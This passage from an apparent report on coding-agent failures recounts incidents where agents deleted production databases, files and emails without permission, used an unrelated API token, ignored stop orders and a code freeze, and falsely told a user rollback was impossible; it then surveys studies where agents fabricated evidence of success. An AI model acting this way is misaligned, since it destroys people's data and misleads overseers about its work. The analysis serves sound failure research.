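In these experiments, a mistake that spread could only produce wrong text. Deployed agents can also delete files, change live databases and shut down services, so a false belief can do harm before anyone reads about it. Most of what is known about such incidents comes from the people who lost data and the companies that sold them the product. Both have a stake in how the incident is described, so it matters who reported each step.

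### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, gives the fullest account.

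The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. According to Crane, it tried on its own initiative to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. That decision was the initial error, since a mismatched credential is an ordinary obstacle and the agent could have reported it and stopped.

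To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know the token could also delete storage.

The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which it identified only by its ID. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the ID. Staging and production may have shared one volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one. In either case, looking up which services used the volume would probably have exposed the mistake.

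Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to reverse the decision. An earlier technical post by Abdelwahab shows how the two methods could differ. The deletion code waited only if a delay flag was on and the request included certain details, such as the user's identity.

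Crane believed the backups had gone too, because Railway's documentation states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system, Stripe, continued to bill them.

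Crane and Railway both confirmed that the lost records were later recovered, 6abc reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible, and much of the weekend's work resulted from that uncertainty.

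Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Their disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit which projects a program can reach but not which operations it can perform there. A token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

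### The missing folder in Gemini CLI

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records his report that the agent permanently deleted his files.

According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Slashdot, a technology news site, reports Gupta's conclusion that only the last file survived. By his account, Windows treats a move to a folder that doesn't exist as a rename, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before.

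If this account is right, the incident is a clear example of a small error cascading. The move commands would have been correct if the folder had existed, and listing the parent folder once before the first move would have shown that it didn't.

The last link is doubtful, though. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter quotes Gupta's caveat that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had written the technical analysis with help from AI. Another reports that Windows gives an error instead of moving several files onto one file name. A third points out that Gupta's theory requires a surviving file called "anuraag_xyz project", which does not appear in the output he published. Some commenters suspect the agent's sandbox, which restricted it to the project folder, but nobody in the thread established where the files went.

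There is stronger evidence that the agent made an assumption without checking it than that it overwrote Gupta's files. His attempts to recover them reportedly failed, but he had been working in a separate test folder, so he lost only experiments.

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent twelve days in July 2025 building software with the coding agent on the development platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and the project's instruction file forbade changes without explicit permission. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that the agent still ran a database push, a command that applies changes to a database, and wiped the data.

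In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while in development, had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never be possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. It is less clear why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin pressed it for reasons, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

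The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY shows a later post by Lemkin saying that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know the options. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes.

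The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might reasonably have started again from nothing. Lemkin checked the answer and found it was false. Hackaday's article repeated the error, reporting that Replit had no rollback feature that could recover the project.

### An inbox and an instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails from the real one.

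Willison quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long context to make room. She says her instruction was lost in the process. If she is right, the deletions were a cascade, because the agent's context no longer contained the instruction to wait.

Yue inferred that cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested she might have left other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. She answered that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the product, notes that the public record doesn't independently confirm her explanation. Checking whether the compacted text contains the instruction would settle much of the question.

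Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 orders it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, with a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and Yue had to run to her computer to end it. Her orders were new, so they weren't in the old text that compaction had condensed. The harness may have held them back until the current loop ended, or the model may have read them and continued anyway.

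The accounts differ on the damage as well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

### The disputed Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make changes. The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage.

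In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The company says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

Both accounts could be largely true. A misconfigured role would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to make the change that way. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but replies that in this case an agent did. Amazon's figures for the size of the outage are precise, but they come from the company with the most to lose.

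A longer chain of errors may have led to the outage. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile commentary, describes the task as fixing a bug in Cost Explorer. The agent might have misdiagnosed the bug and then chosen a repair to fit that diagnosis. It might also have diagnosed the bug correctly but overlooked that customers were using the service. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the agent's trajectory.

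### Long chains and single destructive actions

| Case and task | First known wrong step | What carried it | Missing check | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: routine work in staging | Deleting storage to fix a credential mismatch | A guess about scope and a powerful token | Which services used the volume | Production data unavailable, bookings missing | Old copy first, then the lost data |
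| Gemini CLI: moving files | Assuming that the folder existed | Every later move relied on it | Listing the parent folder | Test files lost | Attempts reportedly failed |
| Replit: building software | Changing the database during a freeze | Access to live data from development | Permission before the change | Live data deleted | Rollback, after the agent had ruled it out |
| OpenClaw: suggesting emails to delete | Acting without approval | A loop of further deletions | Approval before the first deletion | Reportedly over 200 emails | Yue stopped the agent at her computer |
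| Kiro: changing a cloud service | Reportedly choosing to delete and recreate it | Broad permissions | A second person's review | Reportedly 13 hours of outage | Service resumed |

The Gemini CLI and OpenClaw incidents are the clearest cases of an error passing through several steps. In each, a false premise or a missing restriction was followed by many small actions that each added to the damage. If Yue had managed to stop the agent after 20 emails, she would have kept about 180 more emails.

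At Replit, and at Amazon according to the Financial Times, one decision caused nearly all the damage, rather than a small error that grew over time. An alarm that detects accumulating errors would not have helped, because none had accumulated before the agent ran the destructive command.

The PocketOS incident falls between the two. The agent misjudged the repair, searched for a token and guessed what the deletion would affect before it sent the request. Correcting the guess might have prevented the loss of production data, but the agent could still have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to touch. Most of the error's effects spread after the agent had finished. The restored database no longer matched Stripe's records, and the rental firms no longer knew who had booked their cars.

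### Are these ordinary infrastructure failures?

Many engineers mostly blame the systems around the agents. On Hacker News, commenters on Crane's post blamed PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where a program could find it and for keeping no recent backup elsewhere. One was sure a human could have deleted the wrong volume the same way. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such incidents "tool failures" rather than agent failures, although he was writing for Prisma, which sells database tools.

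This view has considerable merit. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the PocketOS token was a dormant fault that a tired engineer or a badly written script could have activated. The companies' remedies also support this view, because none of them makes a model less likely to choose a destructive action. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API, Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and AWS reportedly required peer review.

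Better models don't remove the problem either, because a rare mistake becomes likely when agents do enough work. One Hacker News commenter argued that any failure will eventually happen unless a strong engineering control prevents it. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day can expect one about every 100 days. A model with a tenth of that error rate would still make one about every 1,000 days, which is within the life of most companies.

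Infrastructure explains the extent of the damage better than it explains why the mistake happened. A deployment script runs only the commands someone wrote for it, so it won't respond to a failed login by searching unrelated files for another key. Abdelwahab, who had good reason to treat the PocketOS request as a normal API call, concedes that agents differ from the users Railway designed for. He writes that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that after a mistake an agent tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no measurements, but Yue's screenshot is consistent with his description.

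The argument also fits some cases better than others. Railway's token allowed far more than managing domains required. Gemini CLI, however, needed permission to move Gupta's files because he had asked it to move them. Any access limit that prevented the mistake would also have prevented the task, though a backup would have made the mistake harmless.

Users also decide how much to expose to an agent's errors. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set to ask before it acts, and that some programmers prefer to let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time. Approving actions takes a little attention on every task and helps on very few, so it is easy to see why people turn the setting off.

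### What an agent's confession is worth

The agent's explanation may not show why it broke its rules, although Crane presents it as a confession and as proof that the agent broke them knowingly. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the text in its context, including the wording of the question. If an angry user asks why it broke the rules, it is likely to apologize and list broken rules whether or not those rules affected its actions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when GPT-4 invented a factor to justify its wrong answer about a prime number.

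A commenter in the Gemini CLI discussion on frontpage suggests an easy test in which the user writes a false history where the model did something odd, then asks it why. The model will supply a motive for an act it never performed. Another commenter defends asking, because the model can process a long context faster than its user can, including material that the interface may hide. It might detect, for example, that the harness cut off a command's output. The explanation is therefore a useful lead, provided that someone checks it against the logs.

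The agents' explanations in these cases vary in reliability. Railway's records support the PocketOS agent's admission that it sent the deletion request, but only the agent's own text supports its claim about what it had guessed. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. Gemini CLI wrote only that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", and retellings can easily omit the word "likely".

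The PocketOS confession can also mislead readers about the remedy. The agent quotes a rule that forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, though the rule's intent surely covered it. A reader who takes the confession at face value would conclude that the agent ignored a clear prohibition, but part of the problem may have been that the rule was written for a different danger.

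A better investigation would rerun the agent many times in a sandbox from just before the deletion, with and without an added line stating that the volume belongs to production. The agent's guess about scope would be a plausible cause if adding the line made deletions rare. If the line made no difference, the cause given in the agent's confession would be wrong.

### Which failures become public

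Publicly reported incidents probably overrepresent dramatic deletions and underrepresent quiet errors that pass from step to step. A deleted database makes a good story, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc. Sudden losses are also easy to notice, because customers complain or files are missing. A report built on a false figure, like the ones Singh and Pawar planted, may never be noticed, and a company that finds such an error has little reason to announce it.

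They also leave out mistakes that somebody undid in time. One user on frontpage describes asking Claude to remove an unused function. Claude deleted the whole source file, then noticed the mistake and ran an undo command. The command was wrong for the situation, but it worked because the user had told Claude to save a version after every command. In another case, Claude repeated a finished item on a to-do list and began by deleting the existing database code, which the user had also saved.

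The first mistakes in these cases were much the same as in the famous ones, but a saved copy prevented a catastrophe. This complicates the infrastructure argument, because an agent's error tends to become news when permissions were wide and backups were poor. A collection of news stories will therefore make permissions and backups look like the whole explanation, even if agents are making the same errors everywhere.

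Collections of incidents compiled by victims are also biased. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor to support his case against the company. In one, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these complaints without knowing how many agents with similar access finished their work without incident.

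## Where the first error enters and why it goes uncorrected

Accounts of failed deployments usually start with the damage, and the agent's trajectory rarely becomes public. Benchmarks record the full trajectory of every run, so researchers can trace a failure back to the step that led to it.

### When coding agents go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. They used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a written instruction and a container (an isolated computing environment). A run passes only if the container's final state satisfies a set of tests. They ran seven models in three harnesses on the same 89 tasks and collected 1,794 usable trajectories, of which 1,184 failed.

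In each failed run, annotators marked three points: the decisive error (the origin), the lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of failure. Half of the failed runs had the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the origin typically came about a quarter of the way through.

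Agents had a median of only one step in which to recover, less than the five-step gap between steps 7 and 12. The two figures differ because the runs vary so much. In 39% of runs, the decisive error and the lock-in occurred at the same step, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. The output would have been the same either way, so the agent needed to display the current folder to know where it was. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error. At step 23 git reported that there was no repository.

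The annotators put the lock-in at step 6, but at step 23 the agent could still have looked for the repository and copied the pages into it. Lock-in therefore describes when an agent stopped correcting itself, even if it could still have done so. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction by calling it "empirically unrecoverable".

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked every failed run and made the final decisions. Their agreement on timing was at least 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both people started from the same draft, so two people working from scratch might agree less. The study covers models from 2025 and leaves out runs that crashed or timed out, which may include some of the longest failures.

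### The mistakes that start a cascade

The annotators also gave each decisive error a cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable plan but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
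| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues classify five of these causes as misuse of available information: unverified assumptions, ignored requirements, misread output, disregarded evidence and premature action. Together they account for 58% of the failures, compared with 33% for missing knowledge or skill. Misuse was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with a share that ranged from 44% to 80%.

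In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It used sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then entered a command to create the folder without sudo, followed by a second command, using sudo to add a user group, that would run only if the first succeeded. It got the same message, which was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent took it as another refusal and eventually set everything up in the wrong place, under its own home folder.

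Errors also entered early in the 95 failed runs of agent teams that Wang and colleagues studied. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a corpus of 184 failures with human labels that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The corpus contains 58 long runs by Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team, and 126 shorter runs by teams that an algorithm assembled for each question. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues read, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through the run, and its symptom typically appeared another 67% of the run later.

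In 42% of the 95 runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. Some agents passed placeholder text like YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY to a tool, and the tool reported success. In ten runs the agents never received the real question, because the manager gave them a garbled or different task.

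Claude, a language model, annotated every trajectory in this study, using a separate instance for each, and no person relabelled a sample to check its work. The finding that errors enter early is fairly reliable because the human-checked coding study had the same result. The breakdown by kind of error is less certain because Claude's confidence was high for only 38 of its records.

Both studies used sandboxed tasks. In 92 of the 95 team runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results provide little evidence about accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an early mistake can do its damage immediately.

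### Evidence that nobody acted on

In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already present when the error occurred.

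An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop, but its new plan changed the next action without changing the belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

The study could not have found any successful repairs, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and did not count an error as an origin if agents had fully repaired it. The 60 runs with unused evidence also don't show how often agents ignore evidence, because runs in which agents used it were more likely to succeed and be left out of the sample. They do show that most of these failures were avoidable with information the agents already had.

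The coding study included successful runs, so it gives a better idea of how often agents recover. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, appearing in 74% and 72% of them. Among the runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

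That contrast probably overstates how much responsiveness matters. In failed runs, only responses before the lock-in counted, and the lock-in usually came within a step of the decisive error, whereas agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond. Some of the signals they received may also have been easier to interpret, such as a message that named the missing file.

Responding to an error doesn't help much if the agent misdiagnoses it. After lock-in, agents in 24% of the failed runs mainly tried to repair the wrong problem. These runs continued for a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after lock-in. In another 15%, agents mostly repeated the same failed approach. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after lock-in.

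In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence. Because 84% of these fabrications began at or after the lock-in, fabrication was mostly a consequence of the failure rather than its origin. It also made the error harder to find, since a person who reads only the agent's last message may never learn that the task failed.

Errors can also be hard for an outside observer to see. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run and judge whether it had passed the lock-in. Given just the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the locked-in cases. When it was also given the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. If the task calls for a file in one format and the agent writes another, every command can still run without error, so only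 an observer who knows the requirement can see the mistake. Even with the requirements, the model rarely flagged a run before lock-in.

### How failures differ between domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, compared failures on the web, in operating systems, in databases and in robot simulations. They ran GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks, collected over 3,100 trajectories, and sorted the failures into seven types. These examples illustrate three of the types:

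| Domain | Missed a change or an error | Built on an earlier mistake | Forgot something it still had in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Acted on the wrong profile because a new page hadn't loaded | Repeated a click that had already failed | Added a renewed product after a request for new ones only |
| Operating system | Continued after the system refused a command | Ran commands that depended on a failed one | Deleted a system file it had been told to leave alone |
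| Robots and games | Kept repeating a task after the gripper dropped the block | Continued from a wrong first subtask | Failed to reuse crafting knowledge in Minecraft |
| Database | Wrote queries for an outdated table layout | Reused a table that still included deleted records | Proposed changing tables that were off limits |

The database table with deleted records is a clear example of a cascade, while each repeated click is a new mistake. The repeated clicks are also easier to notice, because a page that doesn't change after a click hints that something is wrong, while a total inflated by deleted records looks like any other total.

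In tests that added subtasks to find where agents break down, the success rate fell sharply in every domain, but at different points. It collapsed after very few additions on web tasks and fell steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up for longer on operating system and database tasks.

This doesn't necessarily mean agents are worse at web tasks. The benchmark lengthens tasks in two ways. One inserts a few extra actions into a task, such as one or two permission checks in an operating system or two or three filters in a database query. The other, which the paper recommends for web and robot work, joins whole tasks together. An ordinary web task, such as finding and buying a pair of headphones, takes at least eight actions, so adding another whole task can add far more work than adding a permission check.

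*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* attributes 72.5% of failures to problems during the run, including bad plans, misunderstood instructions, missed changes and accumulated errors. It attributes the other 27.5% to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions. In the coding study, unverified assumptions alone caused a larger share of failures than these three combined. The studies may cover different domains, but they also classify failures differently. For example, a failed command that an agent takes for a success could count as a false assumption, a missed change or an accumulated error.

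A language model assigned these labels too. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model and one expert scored higher, at 0.84, so the model may have matched that person's reading of the categories more than a shared standard.

### The earliest mistake and the step that would have saved the run

Suppose an agent is planning a museum visit. At step 2 it notes the closing time as 6 pm instead of 5 pm. At step 5 it opens a page with the right time but doesn't correct its note. At step 9 it buys a non-refundable ticket for 5:15 pm, so the visitor can't get in.

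The agent first went wrong at step 2, so that is the step to examine for the cause of the error. Getting any of the three steps right would have saved the visit, though, so a check might go at step 9, which was the last chance to avoid the loss.

The labels in Who&When are supposed to identify the earliest decisive error in each failure. An error is decisive if replacing it with the right action would turn the failure into a success, assuming that earlier steps stay the same and later ones are adjusted to be correct.

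Adjusting the later steps makes the definition of a decisive error broader than it looks. If everything after the correction goes right, fixing even a harmless slip leads to success. The slip would then count as decisive even if the agent had already repaired it and failed for another reason. A stricter test would let the agents continue on their own after the correction. An early correction might then save fewer runs than a late one, because the agents would have more steps in which to make new mistakes.

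The origins that Wang and colleagues identified matched the human labels in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs the origin was earlier than the labelled step, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the assumption behind that step. In the other 11 it was later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure.

Some runs fail even though no single action made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this in simulated customer service, where an agent changes records in a database. After each change, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final records. A change made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the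 task was still achievable. These failures can still originate in a specific error, such as misreading a policy.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores a ranking of possible failure steps rather than a single answer, because annotators with different perspectives choose different steps.

### Finding the responsible step

Even people find this work slow and uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs in Who&When, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When a web search had failed, they sometimes had to visit the same websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

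Language models did much worse. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three methods: giving a model the whole trajectory at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for naming the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the long hand-crafted runs, no method named the exact step more than 8.8% of the time.

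A prediction that is a few steps off can still be useful, because a developer can read the neighbouring steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports tests in which most predictions on the short runs were within five steps of the labelled step, but many on the hand-crafted runs were off by more than 30.

Later methods have improved these scores. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built AgentScope, which turns a trajectory into a graph of its steps and checks it for ten kinds of failure. Depending on the model it used, AgentScope found the labelled step in 25–38% of the short runs and 22–26% of the hand-crafted ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than the methods it compares against, but its own method still identifies the right agent much more often than the right step.

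A more capable model is not always better at finding errors. When judging one step at a time, GPT-4o found 8.9% of the errors that Bi and colleagues had planted in their own runs, and GPT-5.1 found 1.3%. On Who&When, GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain, such as a failed check or the submission of a wrong answer. That step may be a real failure, but picking it counts as a miss if the label marks the first mistake.

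### Answers that no agent wrote

Some labels in Who&When identify an agent as responsible for an answer that came from the experiment's software. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 runs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted ones had crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The search used fixed text patterns, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

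Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent in 21, usually the one that browsed the web. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but correcting it would not necessarily have saved the run, because the filter might still have stopped the orchestrator. A developer who trusted the label would rewrite the browsing agent's instructions, but the harness is what needs fixing, because it should have reported the crash instead of returning a made-up answer.

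This affects 43% of the hand-crafted runs, and therefore the scores of any method tested on them. The harness wrote the answer in these runs, but a method loses credit if it identifies the harness rather than the browsing agent as the source of the error.

### High scores from shortcuts

Planting errors avoids some of the disputes over labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. These errors are much easier to find. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a model asked to judge one step at a time identifies the exact step in 66–72% of the text runs.

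But a planted error may stand out for reasons unrelated to its consequences. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a predictor could match or beat GPT-4.1 on such benchmarks by using cues like a step's position or wording, without comparing one step with another. Such a predictor would be of little use for a real cascade, where every step can look reasonable by itself.

Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time on their data, because they had labelled the last step when the agent gave up. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the same rule did little better than chance. They therefore propose scoring the best rule that uses only a step's position and subtracting that score from every method's. Several published methods still have a clear advantage after this correction.

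The correction would be especially informative for methods that use position as an input. *Error Trace Regression* learns what healthy runs look like, measures how unusual each step of a new run is, and combines that with the step's position to estimate whether the run will fail. It reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for finding the root cause on three agent benchmarks, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability of each step's text. Sensitivity differs from step accuracy, because a method that flags five steps per run can include the right one and still leave the developer to work out which it is.

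### Runs with several errors

Looking for one origin can also be the wrong approach, because some runs have more than one. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, so fixing the first would not have been enough in those runs. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) try to find all the errors in a run by learning which kinds of error tend to lead to others.

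EDGE starts with runs in which annotators have marked every error. For each pair of error types, it calculates how often the first comes before the second and how much more common the second is when the first is present. Suppose agents lose track of their context in 60% of runs with a formatting error and 20% of runs without one. The difference of 40 percentage points suggests a link, but both errors might just be more common on hard tasks.

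EDGE tests some of these links by having a language model rewrite the step with the first error, then regenerating the agent's later reasoning from there. If the second error becomes less common, EDGE treats the link as causal. The link from formatting errors to lost context passed this test. When EDGE analyses a new run, a model lists the errors it detects and then searches for their likely consequences.

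EDGE helps more with naming errors than with locating them. On a set of research tasks, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for naming the types of error present from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100, but the model's accuracy in naming both the type and the exact location rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. On long coding runs, no model in the main comparison got above about 2%.

The test of causal links also misses an important way errors spread, because it reuses all the original tool outputs. If an agent opened the wrong file, the test can correct the file name, but the agent still receives the wrong file's contents.

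## Checking, voting and splitting tasks to stop errors from passing on

Finding the step that made a run fail can take hours, and by then the harm has happened. A check between two steps can stop an error before the next step uses it, even if nobody learns what caused it. For example, a program could compare the deadline in a summary with the deadline in the original document before the planning step runs.

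### What a check saves and what false alarms cost

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, a verifier catches a share c of the errors, and the system redoes those steps correctly. The error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − c). If e is 1% and c is 90%, it falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. If the verifier catches only half of the errors, the chance rises to 61%.

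In practice, second attempts can also fail, and verifiers sometimes reject correct results. If the verifier rejects a share f of correct results, it sends back ec + (1 − e)f of all steps. With f at 5%, it sends back about 5.9 steps in every 100, of which about 5 were already correct. If the system redoes each of these once, with the same 1% error rate and no second check, the final error rate is about 0.16% instead of 0.1%. With f at 20%, it is about 0.31%.

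Checking every new attempt until one passes removes most of that extra error. The final error rate is then e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)], which is about 0.11% when f is 5% and 0.13% when f is 20%. False alarms now mainly add time, with each step taking about 1.26 attempts on average when f is 20%. But the formula assumes that each attempt and each verdict is independent. A verifier that always rejects one particular right answer keeps the loop running until a wrong answer passes or the harness stops retrying.

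Checks also have to be frequent enough to catch an error before its symptom appears. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the symptom appeared a median of 5 steps after an agent made something up and 8.5 steps after it misread something, so a check every tenth step would often come too late. The harness should also hold back the next step until the check passes, because agents often ignore contrary evidence they already have.

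*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system in which agents reanalyse published studies using different methods. One agent first has to reproduce the study's main result from its data, and no later agent starts until the numbers match. No agent checks its own work. The first check is strong because the number to match is already published, although someone still has to decide which of a study's estimates is the main one. The system records that choice so that a person can review it before the run.

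### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to check every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

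The MAKER system makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The next call receives the new position but none of the earlier reasoning. Earlier mistakes therefore can't influence the model by example, but a wrong position would still ruin everything after it.

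MAKER therefore samples each move repeatedly until one answer has three more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

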